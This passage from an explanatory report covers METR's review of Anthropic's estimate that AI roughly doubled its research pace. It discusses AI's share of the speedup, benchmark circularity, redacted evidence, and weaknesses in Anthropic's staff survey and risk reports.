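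Outsiders could not have seen the same acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document and rose to 1.9 once recent internal models were included. Someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would raise it by a factor of about 1.6. If the pace is really only 1.1 times the old one, AI would be responsible for only about 0.08 of the extra 0.1.

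These figures do not come from an experiment, and METR calls its judgment about AI's share substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. More chips could contribute, as Tadepalli argued, and so could new training methods. Epoch AI associated an earlier acceleration with reasoning models, which were produced by new training methods. According to Cotra, Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause.

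The acceleration was larger than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Yet agents at OpenAI completed far fewer long tasks than a literal reading of benchmark horizons would suggest. These findings are compatible because researchers can get a lot of help from agents that often fail, as in the three-hour example, especially if they run several at once. In October, OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day.

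### Benchmarks on both sides

Checking research benchmarks against the 1.9-fold estimate is only partly circular, even though the estimate itself comes from benchmarks. RE-Bench measures how well a model can do research, whereas the growth of AECI measures how fast a company produces better models. If agents that score well on research tasks speed up the work, AECI should rise faster afterwards.

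Anthropic's next model could do better on RE-Bench and gain more points than usual on AECI even if agents contributed nothing to the research. This might happen, for example, if Anthropic bought ten times as many training tasks that a program can score. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so we can't infer that models are also improving twice as fast at choosing experiments or designing evaluations.

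The redacted evidence might help distinguish these explanations. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain. The hidden evidence may therefore be stronger than AECI but still inconclusive. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Success rates by task length, like OpenAI's, would at least let outsiders compare the company's benchmark scores with its daily work.

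### Anthropic's survey and risk reports

METR had already found problems with how Anthropic assessed its own automation. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model.

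METR had significant objections to the survey's small sample, its wording and its answers, which were too coarse. If a survey asks only whether a model could replace a junior researcher, a respondent who thinks it could do 80% of the job and one who thinks it could do 10% will both answer no. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which would change the result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people.

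The report's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the report to rely on. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Contrived tasks therefore contributed to a judgment that the company's survey could not support.

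METR recommended a larger sample, finer response options and more leading indicators of progress. Its own survey of technical workers was larger and more detailed than Anthropic's, but it covered people at many organisations, so it could not replace a good survey of Anthropic's staff.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report called the speedup from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2, the threshold in the company's safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

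METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, whether or not those models had crossed the threshold. The later estimate had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement could have shown whether the company was above or below 2.
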